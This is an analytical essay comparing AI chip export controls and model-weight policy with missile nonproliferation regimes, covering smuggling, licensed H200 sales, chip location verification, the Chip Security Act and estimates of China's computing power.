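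A developer that distils through its own accounts can probably be slowed in this way. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that it is harder to stop a developer from buying conversations from somebody else. If a software company uses Claude lawfully for a year and then sells its records, Anthropic sees only a genuine customer. The parts in Houthi missiles often took a similar path. China has warned of countermeasures if Washington tries to constrain its AI models, so stronger measures could also harm diplomatic relations.

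### Open release

The government has chosen to allow the publication of weights, and in that respect it is closer to France's sale of the Black Shahine missile than to smuggling. Publishing weights also makes the model available to everyone, including the companies and armies that the chip controls target.

As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed ones by some months, which fits Mallaby's estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models. Such estimates depend on the tests used, and they compare only publicly available models. The leading American laboratories have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap is larger when those are included.

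Open release and distillation also reinforce each other. DeepSeek and Alibaba are among the companies accused of copying American models, and both publish weights. If the accusations are correct, some abilities of a closed American model are already in files anyone can download, without anyone having to steal the original weights.

### A file compared with a missile part

Model weights are harder for a government to control than missile parts. A gyroscope is useless without an engine, an airframe and somebody who can put them together, whereas a file of weights is the finished model. Copying is also harder to detect than the diversion of hardware. Nvidia's auditors could establish that some of Megaspeed's chips were not where they should have been, but a developer cannot detect copied weights by checking what is missing, because the original file is still there.

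In practice, governments cannot recall a missile part once it is in another country. They also cannot recall a published model, even from their own citizens, because nobody knows who has a copy.

Other differences favour the controls. A thief still needs chips to run the model at scale. A stolen model also goes out of date much faster than a missile. Iraq's old cruise missiles still got past the defences in 2003, whereas a language model can lose its commercial edge in less than a year. This is reassuring if a government is worried about competition, but less so if it is worried that a model can help somebody make a biological weapon, because that ability does not fade when a better model appears.

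Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, gives the copier much less than the weights would. The copier learns only what it thinks to ask about, and it still needs a strong model of its own and the chips to train it. It also cannot copy a model that stays inside the laboratory, so it will usually be behind the developer. Distillation is closer to taking apart a purchased Scud, as North Korean engineers did, than to stealing the factory's drawings. Taking Scuds apart was enough to start a missile industry, though it took years and a good deal of foreign help.

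### Whether to control open release

The best argument for controlling publication is that it cannot be undone. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer close a user's account or correct the model if it turns out to be dangerous, as it could if it only sold access. Users can also retrain an open model to remove its safeguards. Anthropic similarly argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's protections. Publication weakens the chip controls too, because it gives a barred developer the result of a training run that it may not have had the chips to carry out.

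A control could delay the release of model weights instead of banning it. BIS argued in 2025 that slowing the spread of closed weights would give officials time to understand the risks of each generation of models before it was available worldwide. The same reasoning would support a waiting period before a developer could publish an unusually capable model.

Opponents of controls can point to the benefits of open models. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and researchers can examine how it works inside. Small companies can use one without depending on a supplier that might raise its prices or withdraw the product. Cremean argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and thinks this explains why American agencies have imposed so few. Controls on weights may also be unconstitutional. In the 1990s the United States required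 licences to publish encryption software abroad, and in 1999 a federal appeals panel found that the rules violated freedom of speech. The court later withdrew that opinion for a rehearing, and the government relaxed the rules. No court has settled whether weights count as speech.

The main weakness in the case for an American control is that American companies do not publish the best open models. If Washington stopped them from publishing open models, users would download Chinese ones. Huang's warning about driving customers to Huawei applies more strongly to models than to chips, because a Chinese factory can make only a limited number of chips, while a model can be downloaded any number of times. The Heritage Foundation made much the same objection to the missile regime.

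This objection is much weaker when a company is about to publish a model well ahead of every other open model. The release would give the world a new ability, and delaying it by six months would delay the spread of that ability by about as long. For weaker models, I think an American control would burden American companies and researchers while protecting almost nothing. A rule that covered only models well ahead of the other open ones would mirror the floor in 4E091, and it would work only as long as Chinese developers stayed behind or their government imposed something similar.

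## Inspections, supplier discipline and limits built into devices

Nobody can recall a published model, but governments still have chances to stop hardware from leaking after they have written the rules. They can inspect buyers, for example by counting the servers in a data centre, hold other suppliers to the same restrictions, or have manufacturers build limits into the product. Missile controls used all three methods, mostly halfheartedly.

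### Visits to missile buyers

An end-use check is an official visit, before or after shipment, to confirm who has an item and what they are using it for. GAO, which found the gap in the American catch-all clause, also counted the visits made in fiscal years 1998 to 2002 for cruise missiles, drones and related parts.

| Department | What it approved | Visits after shipment | Visits that found a problem |
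|---|---|---|---|
| State | 786 licences | 4 | 3 |
| Commerce | 2,490 licences | 29 | 1 of the 24 with a reported result |
| Defense | More than 500 cruise missiles | None known | None |

State had attached conditions to 480 of its licences, limiting how the buyer could use the goods, and visited none of those buyers. Its officials said the programme was only meant to confirm that the right buyer had the goods, and that they had made few visits because many of the buyers were well-known users in friendly countries. But 129 of the licences were for countries outside the MTCR, such as Egypt, Israel and India. Goods could also be diverted through friendly countries. In 2002, 26% of State's unfavourable checks on all kinds of arms involved possible diversion through allied countries in Europe.

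Commerce had written guidance on which missile technologies and destinations should get a visit or a check before licensing. GAO applied the guidance to the 2,490 licences and found that 20 qualified. Commerce had chosen two of them, and officials could not explain why it had not chosen the other 18.

Officials in Britain, France and Italy reported no visits to check on cruise missiles or drones their countries had exported. South Africa was the only other supplier to tell GAO that it made such visits regularly.

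State found problems on three of its four visits, but four visits are too few to support an estimate. GAO concluded that nobody knew how many buyers were breaking the conditions.

### Visits to data centres

BIS does the same job for AI chips. In 2024 it had fewer than 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million to control every kind of dual-use export, with one export control officer for South-East Asia and Australia. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026. BIS made roughly 1,500 end-use checks in 2023, but across all goods, not just chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* calls BIS's resources "extremely constrained".

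One inspection visit can cover a much larger share of the trade in AI chips than in missile parts such as gyroscopes. Nvidia's disputed audit of Megaspeed covered more than 10,000 chips for each data-centre operator visited.

Missing paperwork was a bigger problem for inspectors than travel. Buyers in Malaysia generally needed no licence before November 2026, so BIS had no application naming the site and no licence conditions to check. The new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries should give inspectors both.

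Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a buyer who expects an inspection can move incriminating equipment first, which is why nuclear inspectors arrive at short notice. Rehman writes as a lay reader of the bill, but the allegation that smugglers copied serial numbers onto other machines before inspections supports the point.

In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some shipments of advanced chips they thought likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can expose a smuggling route, but only if officials already suspect the shipment and nobody finds the device when repacking the goods.

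### Suppliers who read the rules differently

Inspections matter less when a supplier approves a sale that its partners wanted to prevent. When France agreed to sell the Black Shahine cruise missile to the United Arab Emirates, American officials objected, and the dispute was partly about how to measure range. A cruise missile burns less fuel at high altitude, so it can fly much farther than its advertised range. The MTCR adopted a new definition of range in 2002, but GAO found that members still disagreed about whether particular missiles could be modified to fly farther. Members also questioned Russia's help with India's Brahmos missile, when Russia belonged to the MTCR and India did not.

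The United States protested to other governments about at least 14 actual or proposed transfers of cruise missile or drone technology. It stopped five, failed to stop two and partly succeeded with one. The other six were still in progress or had unknown outcomes. Nine of the 14 involved items on the MTCR's list, and in six of those nine the government concerned was an MTCR member.

The United States later loosened the rules itself. The American Reaper and other large drones fall in Category I, the regime's most restricted class. While the United States limited its own sales, China, which is outside the regime, sold large armed drones to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Iraq. American diplomats asked the other members to relax the rule for drones that fly slower than 800 km/h, but the members did not reach consensus. In July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat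 such drones as Category II anyway. In September 2025 it went further and said it would review exports of large drones as it reviews exports of fighter aircraft.

In both decisions, the United States reinterpreted the common list without changing its text. The regime allows this because every government decides on its own licences. Supporters could fairly say that American restraint had mostly helped Chinese manufacturers, but any member that wants to sell drones could use the same reasoning.

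### CoCom and the chip toolmakers

CoCom's rules were stricter than the MTCR's, because a member needed the others' consent to sell a listed item to the Soviet bloc, but members did not always cooperate. In 1957 Britain abandoned the tougher list that CoCom had kept for China, and most of the others followed. In 1982 President Reagan tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Their governments told them to honour their contracts, and he dropped the sanctions within months. In the same decade Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway were caught selling the Soviet Union machine tools and controllers that could make quieter submarine propellers.

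Lind and Mastanduno point out that allies tire of control lists that keep growing. Today's chip controls depend on fewer allies, because the main toolmakers are in only three countries, but those allies must give up a larger market to comply.

So far the allies have used their own laws. The Netherlands has required licences for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet lithography machines since September 2023, and it has never licensed the company's most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, for China. Japan added 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to its control list in July 2023. Taiwan put Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC on its list of restricted buyers in June 2025. These laws mostly don't apply beyond each government's border. The Dutch government can refuse a licence for a Dutch machine but, like other allied governments, has no real equivalent of the foreign direct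 product rule.

### The H200 decision

The United States, rather than an ally, made the largest relaxation of the chip controls. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China in return for a 25% fee to the American government, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China*. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has considerably more memory.

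The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried this out on 15 January with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced a presumption of refusal for these sales with case-by-case review. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, more than four times the ordinary control threshold of 4,800, and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB a second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Without that last condition, Nvidia could have halved a B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000, to make a new chip for China just below the limit, much as it had sold China chips just below earlier limits.

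The exporter has to certify several other things:

- Sales to China will not delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need.
- Total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- An independent laboratory in the United States will test a sample from each shipment to confirm the chip's performance.
- The buyer will screen its own remote users, and the application will list those based in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries.

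The policy applies only to chips shipped from the United States to users in China or Macau. Alibaba can therefore apply to ship H200s to Hangzhou with some chance of approval, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faces a presumption of refusal for the same chips.

BIS expected the change to add about 100 applications a year, compared with the roughly 500 missile-related licences that Commerce issued each year in GAO's study. With so few applications, officials could in principle visit every buyer, but in China they need the cooperation of the Chinese Commerce Ministry, which has sometimes delayed visits.

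The conditions protect American customers' supply better than they protect against military use. A group of Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's armed forces and its cyberattacks, Newsday reports. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks the sales ease China's shortage of computing power in the short term without weakening its push for Chinese chips, as they were supposed to.

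### Erosion by licence and by leak

Governments spread cruise missiles mainly by approving sales. In the five years that GAO studied, the Defense Department alone agreed to transfer more than 500 cruise missiles, about 30% of them to countries outside the MTCR. Customs investigators, by contrast, had completed only the two drone cases already mentioned.

By contrast, more AI chips have so far entered China through smuggling than under the new licensing policy. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s entered mainland China under that policy, while Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling in 2024 and 2025 is equivalent to 660,000 H100s. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 290,000, is about seven times the licensed figure.

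That could change quickly. If American customers bought a million H200s, the 50% cap would let Nvidia send half a million to China, about three quarters of what smugglers are thought to have moved in two years. No smuggling ring could expand so fast. Licensed sales have stayed low partly for commercial and political reasons. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter.

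Licensed sales are easier to stop than leaks, because officials know who the buyer is and can refuse the next order. They cannot recover chips already delivered, though, and whether they refuse depends on who is in office. The AI Overwatch Act, one of the bills that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach to the annual defence bill, would limit officials' discretion. It would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips.

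### Speed limits in navigation receivers

Another way to control a product is to build in limits that prevent restricted uses. Many civilian satellite-navigation receivers stop giving a position when they calculate they are moving faster than 1,000 knots (about 515 metres a second) or flying higher than 60,000 feet (about 18 km). The figures come from Cold War control lists, and hobbyists still call them "CoCom limits". A receiver that worked beyond them needed a licence as a military item, so manufacturers programmed ordinary models to shut down. The MTCR's list now covers airborne receivers that work above 600 metres a second.

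The limit matters for ballistic missiles, which to travel 300 km have to reach roughly 1,700 metres a second, more than three times the speed at which the receiver stops working. But a typical cruise missile flies at about 250 metres a second and a propeller drone like the Shahed at about 50. Both can use a shop-bought receiver without reaching the limit, and investigators have found civilian navigation modules in Russian drones.

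The limit is also not hard to get round, because it is a few lines of software in the receiver. Some manufacturers apply it only when both speed and height are too great, so their receivers keep working on balloons, which fly high but slowly. Balloon enthusiasts share lists of these models. Engineers have also written free software that turns a general-purpose radio into a receiver with no limit. How much the restriction slowed any missile programme is unknown. It probably hindered amateurs more than governments, which could build receivers themselves or rely on gyroscopes and accelerometers.

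The United States built a second limit into the GPS signal itself, deliberately blurring the civilian signal until May 2000 so that ordinary users could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. Users near a fixed station of known position could use it to measure the error and subtract it, and commercial services sold the correction. President Clinton then switched the blurring off, which gave cruise missile makers the accuracy that had worried GAO.

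Nvidia tried something similar in February 2021, releasing a gaming card that ran at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. It hoped this would leave more cards for gamers. The next month it accidentally published software that removed the limit, and by 2022 miners had found ways round it on most cards. The miners had a strong financial reason to try, as a Chinese AI company would.

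### Working out where a chip is

Current proposals for AI chips are more modest and would show where a chip is without stopping it from working. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise about a study he wrote with two colleagues at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They compared inspections in person, by post and by video, inventory software, and several ways for a chip to establish its own position. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only inspections in person and ping-based checks passed.

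A ping-based check uses the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted server sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The time gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light in a fibre-optic cable covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply four milliseconds after sending a query, the chip is within 400 km and could be in Kuala Lumpur. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so the round trip by cable would take at least 26 milliseconds, which a smuggler could lengthen but not shorten.

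This makes the method harder to fool than satellite navigation, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), which estimated that setting up such a system would cost under $1 million. It is also much less precise. CSET's best figure for accuracy is about 20 miles, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which is enough to tell Malaysia from China but not neighbouring data centres from each other. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be congested.

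The secret key is the weak point. Somebody with a chip in a laboratory may be able to extract its key and put it in a computer in Malaysia, which would then answer location checks while the chip works in Shenzhen. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by tiny peculiarities of its hardware instead of by a key. Their method identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another idea, in which servers confirm that they are still beside the machines they were installed with.

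CSET also simulated more than 10 million combinations of costs and smuggling patterns, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. The result depends on the simulation's assumptions, and Feldgoise says pings have serious limitations and that nobody can know how much smuggling they would deter. He sees inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up suspicious replies.

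### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. By early December 2026 it was due to go into the defence bill but was not yet law. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, which Rehman quotes, gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Ping-based checks and periodic audits at the buyer's site would both qualify, and the department would choose.

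The requirement appears to apply to chips exported or transferred after it takes effect. If so, it would miss chips already in foreign data centres, unless they moved again, and chips already smuggled into China.

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nothing was put in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

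Nvidia moved some way towards the bill on 30 November, the day before Jensen Huang faced Congress. It said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It gave no start date. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, cites Bloomberg's view that the move was a shift from the company's past opposition to tighter controls.

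Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, fewer than Megaspeed alone imported. It began as a service for customers who want to monitor the health of their own machines. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it also uses cryptography to check that a chip is genuine and unaltered. CSET thought inventory tools in general were not secure enough, and a tool that the customer runs is obviously weak when the customer is the suspect. The tool could still help if Nvidia treated a chip that stopped reporting as a warning and held back the customer's next order. Nvidia would have required the sham company in Bangkok to install it only if it had classed the company as a cloud provider.

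### Security and trust

Nvidia has publicly objected that a feature built to control chips could also be used to attack them. In August 2025 it said that its products "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers would find them, Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained a backdoor.

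Supporters reply that the bill does not ask for one. *The Chip Security Act*, from CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, quotes a clause saying that nobody may read the act as requiring a kill switch or a geofence, meaning a function that disables a chip outside a permitted area. This answers most of Nvidia's argument, since a chip that signs a random number need not reveal its owner's data or accept any command. Some risk remains, because an attacker might find a flaw in the code that handles the requests, and the keys must be protected for years. Nvidia has made Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers, so it can hardly object to location checks in principle.

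Honest buyers may also resent the checks. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the November rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He did not yet know whether they would slow his business, but said that customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance. He would still install Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval. Buyers accepted the speed limit in navigation receivers because few of them noticed it and it sent no data to a foreign government. A location check does send such data, and customers who dislike that can consider Huawei's chips, though Huawei has few to spare.

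A chip's location is also weak evidence of who is using it. Tech Policy Press gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be serving an American company or a group with ties to China. A ping would return the same answer in both cases. Location checks could catch a server on its way to Shenzhen, but finding a hidden Chinese tenant still takes the ownership research that the November rule requires.

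CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether controls inside a chip can replace enforcement by officials. Location checks cannot replace it, because they only tell officials where to look. Suppose a million chips abroad had to respond to a location check once a month and 1% failed to do so for innocent reasons, such as repairs or a broken connection. BIS would have to account for 10,000 chips every month, equivalent to 1,250 eight-chip servers. It could clear most of them by telephone, but it would need many more people in South-East Asia to visit the rest.

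## How much leakage would defeat the purpose

A very small leak can defeat a missile control. Shipping companies reroute their vessels after only a handful of hits, so an armed group that fires a few missiles a week at a narrow strait can keep out much of the trade that normally passes through it, as the Houthis did in the Red Sea from late 2023.

A handful of AI training chips, by contrast, achieves almost nothing. At 40% of their peak speed, 500 H100s would take about 16 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in BIS's abandoned control on model weights. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of processors used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 25,000, and cites estimates that training could take millions by 2030.

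The contrast is real but less sharp than it sounds, because a few missiles can frighten shippers but cannot defeat a state with air defences, and a few hundred chips are more than enough to run a trained model. The same 500 H100s together have 40 terabytes of memory, enough for perhaps thirty copies of a trillion-parameter model, and each copy can serve many people at once.

How much leakage a control can tolerate depends on its purpose. The limit depends on a rival state's share of the world's computing power if the aim is to hold back its AI industry, and on the smallest set of chips that can run the model if the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from a small group.

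### China's share of the world's computing power

Two recent estimates, one from ChinaTalk and one from the Institute for Progress, divide the computing power available to Chinese companies by source. The South Korean news report *"中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상* (정, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal for the Institute's estimate, which dates from October 2026.

| | ChinaTalk | Institute for Progress |
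|---|---|---|
| Total, in H100-equivalents | 2.8 million | 4.6 million by the end of 2026 |
| Smuggled into China | 16% | 22% |
| Rented abroad | 36% | 24% |
| Made in China or bought legally | 48% | 54% |

The rented share is the least certain figure. ChinaTalk's median is about a million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Both estimates still attribute about half of China's computing power to smuggling and rentals, and Grunewald puts the combined share at almost half. If these estimates are right, leaks have roughly doubled the computing power Chinese companies can use.

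One researcher counted chips to reach ChinaTalk's total, and a colleague checked it by separately estimating how many chips China's AI services and training runs would need. Both arrived at about 2.8 million. The colleague said in ChinaTalk's second article that the estimate involved a good deal of guesswork, so the match may be partly luck.

Chinese figures are a more independent check. Trivium China (2026) reports that Inner Mongolia has 277 EFLOPS of AI computing power (one EFLOPS is a billion billion operations a second), roughly 17% of the national total. That implies a national total of about 1,630 EFLOPS, equivalent to 1.6 million H100s if officials count 16-bit operations. ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China is 1.8 million, excluding rented ones.

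Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that since 2022 about 72% of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. That ratio of about seven to one leaves out the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. OpenAI alone has about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

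The gap between the largest sites is wider still. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted cooling units in satellite images of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia to estimate how much power its computers could use. They then worked out which Huawei chips would have filled the buildings, assuming four months between a chip's sale and its installation. They estimated that the campus has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, has about 14 times as much.

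China has a slightly larger site than Horinger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates 123,000 H100-equivalents at a data centre that ByteDance may use, about a ninth of Colossus 2's capacity. Chinese developers do not depend on such sites alone. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought in about eight times Horinger's capacity by the end of 2025, although in scattered lots.

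### What the gap has bought

The American lead in models is much smaller than the lead in chips. In October 2026, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the best Chinese models were three to six months behind the best American ones. They thought the gap could grow to nine months if American companies shut down distillation completely. *China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh 2026) summarises The Information's report of these internal discussions. The estimate is more credible than a public statement because the researchers were talking among themselves, but it too leaves out models that American companies have not released.

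A sixfold or sevenfold advantage in chips seems large for a lead of a few months. One reason the lead is not longer is that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier development, as Epoch AI found. American companies use much of theirs to serve customers. The chip advantage may have a clearer effect on sales. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, though low prices and free models also explain part of that difference.

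Chinese developers say a shortage of chips limits them. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, got the vast majority of its access to Nvidia chips through data centres outside China, and those chips were vital in training its Kimi K3 model in the summer of 2026. It has since dropped a planned $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, according to Parekh. Moonshot expects that losing all foreign computing power would lengthen the time between its main models from six months to more than a year, 정 reports. Z.AI is having trouble developing GLM-5.5, which it had planned to release in November.

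These companies want looser rules, so their complaints are weaker evidence than cancelled contracts. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), though some of it may resume once operators get licences.

Money and policy also limit Chinese firms. In written testimony for a House committee, Kyle Chan listed access to capital as a constraint alongside access to chips, and said that Beijing cares more than American companies do about efficient models, wide adoption and robots. A Chinese company may therefore train a smaller model because it has fewer chips or because it is following a different plan.

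### Falling costs

The strongest evidence against the controls is how quickly AI becomes cheaper. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test, for example, fell 750-fold in under 18 months, from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Rates vary a great deal between tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold a year for one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold for a harder one.

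These are mostly prices for running models, and part of the fall comes from newer chips that Chinese companies cannot legally buy. But better methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, and developers publish many of those methods. Suppose training a model takes 100,000 chips today and the requirement falls threefold a year. A developer would need about 11,000 chips in two years and about 400 in five. If the requirement fell tenfold a year, 100 chips would be enough after three years. At these rates, a few hundred chips, which cannot train a frontier model today, could train an equally capable one within about five years.

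By the same reasoning, a large advantage in chips gives only a short lead. If the number of chips needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, a developer with 1/g of the leader's chips can match the leader's present model after log g ÷ log r years. The slower rate below is the threefold fall in the example, and the faster one is Epoch AI's 13-fold.

| Yearly fall in chips needed | Lag with a sixfold gap | Lag with a twelvefold gap |
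|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 20 months | 27 months |
| 13-fold | 8 months | 12 months |

This rough calculation assumes that both sides devote the same share of their chips to training and learn of new methods at the same time. It also treats the falling cost of running a model as a guide to the cost of training one. DeepSeek's researchers estimated a shorter lag than any in the table. Distillation and the use of many American chips to serve customers instead of training models could explain the difference.

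The calculation is more useful for judging changes in the gap. Doubling the gap in computing power adds the same number of months to the American lead whatever the gap's size, about three to eight at these rates. If leaks have doubled China's computing power, they have shortened the lead by a similar amount.

### Whether Huawei would have grown anyway

Sceptics such as Lewis and Huang argue that controls also create competitors. Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI. During the same period it overtook Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes this to a pause in Nvidia's official exports after Washington tightened its controls on the H20.

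The controls almost certainly caused much of that change in market share, since Huang said Nvidia had 95% of the Chinese market before them. Beijing also contributed by blocking Nvidia imports and pressing companies to buy Chinese chips.

Without the controls, Huawei would probably be making more and better AI chips. It was already trying to compete, having released CANN, its software for programming AI chips, in 2018, four years before the first AI controls. A teardown found that its leading chip of 2025 contained TSMC dies and South Korean memory, both of which American rules now deny it. Epoch AI estimates that about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips will use stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and that half will use a slower type because high-bandwidth memory is scarce.

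Forecasts of Huawei's growth differ partly because they look at different components. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated that Chinese factories could make tens of millions of Huawei's dies a year if they made nothing else, more than enough for domestic demand. Epoch AI looked at memory and forecast that Huawei would make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, about what Nvidia ships in two weeks. With only Chinese memory, Huawei might stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028. Both forecasts can be right, because a chip needs memory as well as dies. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

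The controls may help Huawei most with software. Nvidia's programs improved partly because leading AI companies kept finding faults in them, and Chinese developers who have no alternative could do the same for Huawei's CANN software. That process is at an early stage. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek now plans to order many Huawei chips for a data centre of about one gigawatt. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese processors. If this is true, Chinese hardware can already train very large models.

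The satellites Lewis describes are a clearer example of a control that created a product. Without American controls, nobody could have marketed a satellite as free of them. It is harder to say how many sales American firms lost as a result, because European companies were already building satellites and would have competed for some of the same customers.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study, helps show how much substitution could matter by comparing two American policies. Under the first, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent chips from large American cloud companies. Under the second, Washington stops smuggling, unlicensed rentals and H200 sales. The table gives the 2030 ratio, under each policy, of computing power in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms.

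| American policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on rentals | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict enforcement | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Suppose Huang is entirely right that strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly and that a deal would have kept it slow. The American advantage in computing power would then be five to one in 2030 under either policy. Strict enforcement would still have given the United States a larger advantage in 2027, about twelve to one against seven to one under a deal. But American companies would lose sales, and in 2030 China would own its computing power instead of renting part of it from American companies that could cut it off. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and Rhodium Group thinks the most likely policy is a muddle between the two.

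### A lead over a rival state

If the aim is to keep the United States ahead of China, leaks reduce the benefit of the controls gradually. Even with smuggling and rentals, the United States has several times China's computing power. Smuggling alone is unlikely to close that gap, but licensed sales could close a good part of it. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029.

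The value of a few extra months depends largely on whether AI will soon improve itself and settle the race. Mallaby has given up that idea, but Anthropic and others who favour tight controls still take it seriously. They also argue that the United States can slow its own development for safety only if China slows down too. On that view, a lead also gives a developer time for testing, since a company nine months ahead can pause for three and still be six months ahead. Huang regards self-improvement as another step in the ordinary course of AI development. If he is right, the extra months are worth as much as an ordinary commercial lead.

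Computing power also matters after models are trained. A country with six times as many chips can run roughly six times as many copies of a model for research, business or its armed forces, even if the other side's models score just as well on tests. But some uses need few chips. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that open models let Chinese factories use AI without the latest hardware and then collect industrial data that foreign competitors do not have. Even completely successful controls on training chips could leave China with this advantage.

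### Time to prepare for small groups

If the aim is to keep a dangerous ability from small groups, the ratio of computing power between two countries hardly matters, and the hardware needed for a given ability gets cheaper every year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several measures. Some small models probably do better on tests than in practice, so the true lag may be longer. But controls on data-centre chips will not lengthen it much for a group that can download the model and buy the card in a shop.

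Chip controls can still help indirectly. The best open models are Chinese, so slowing Chinese developers also delays when anyone can download a model with a given ability. Moonshot forecasts a year or more between models instead of six months, which suggests that the delay could be noticeable. It would last only until an American company published an equally capable model, and the 13-fold yearly fall in cost would keep shortening it.

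The value of a few months' delay depends on the danger. If a model can find flaws in widely used software, the companies that maintain the software could use the same model to find and fix many of them in that time. Developing and stockpiling a vaccine usually takes much longer, so a few months would help against a disease only if governments had already started.
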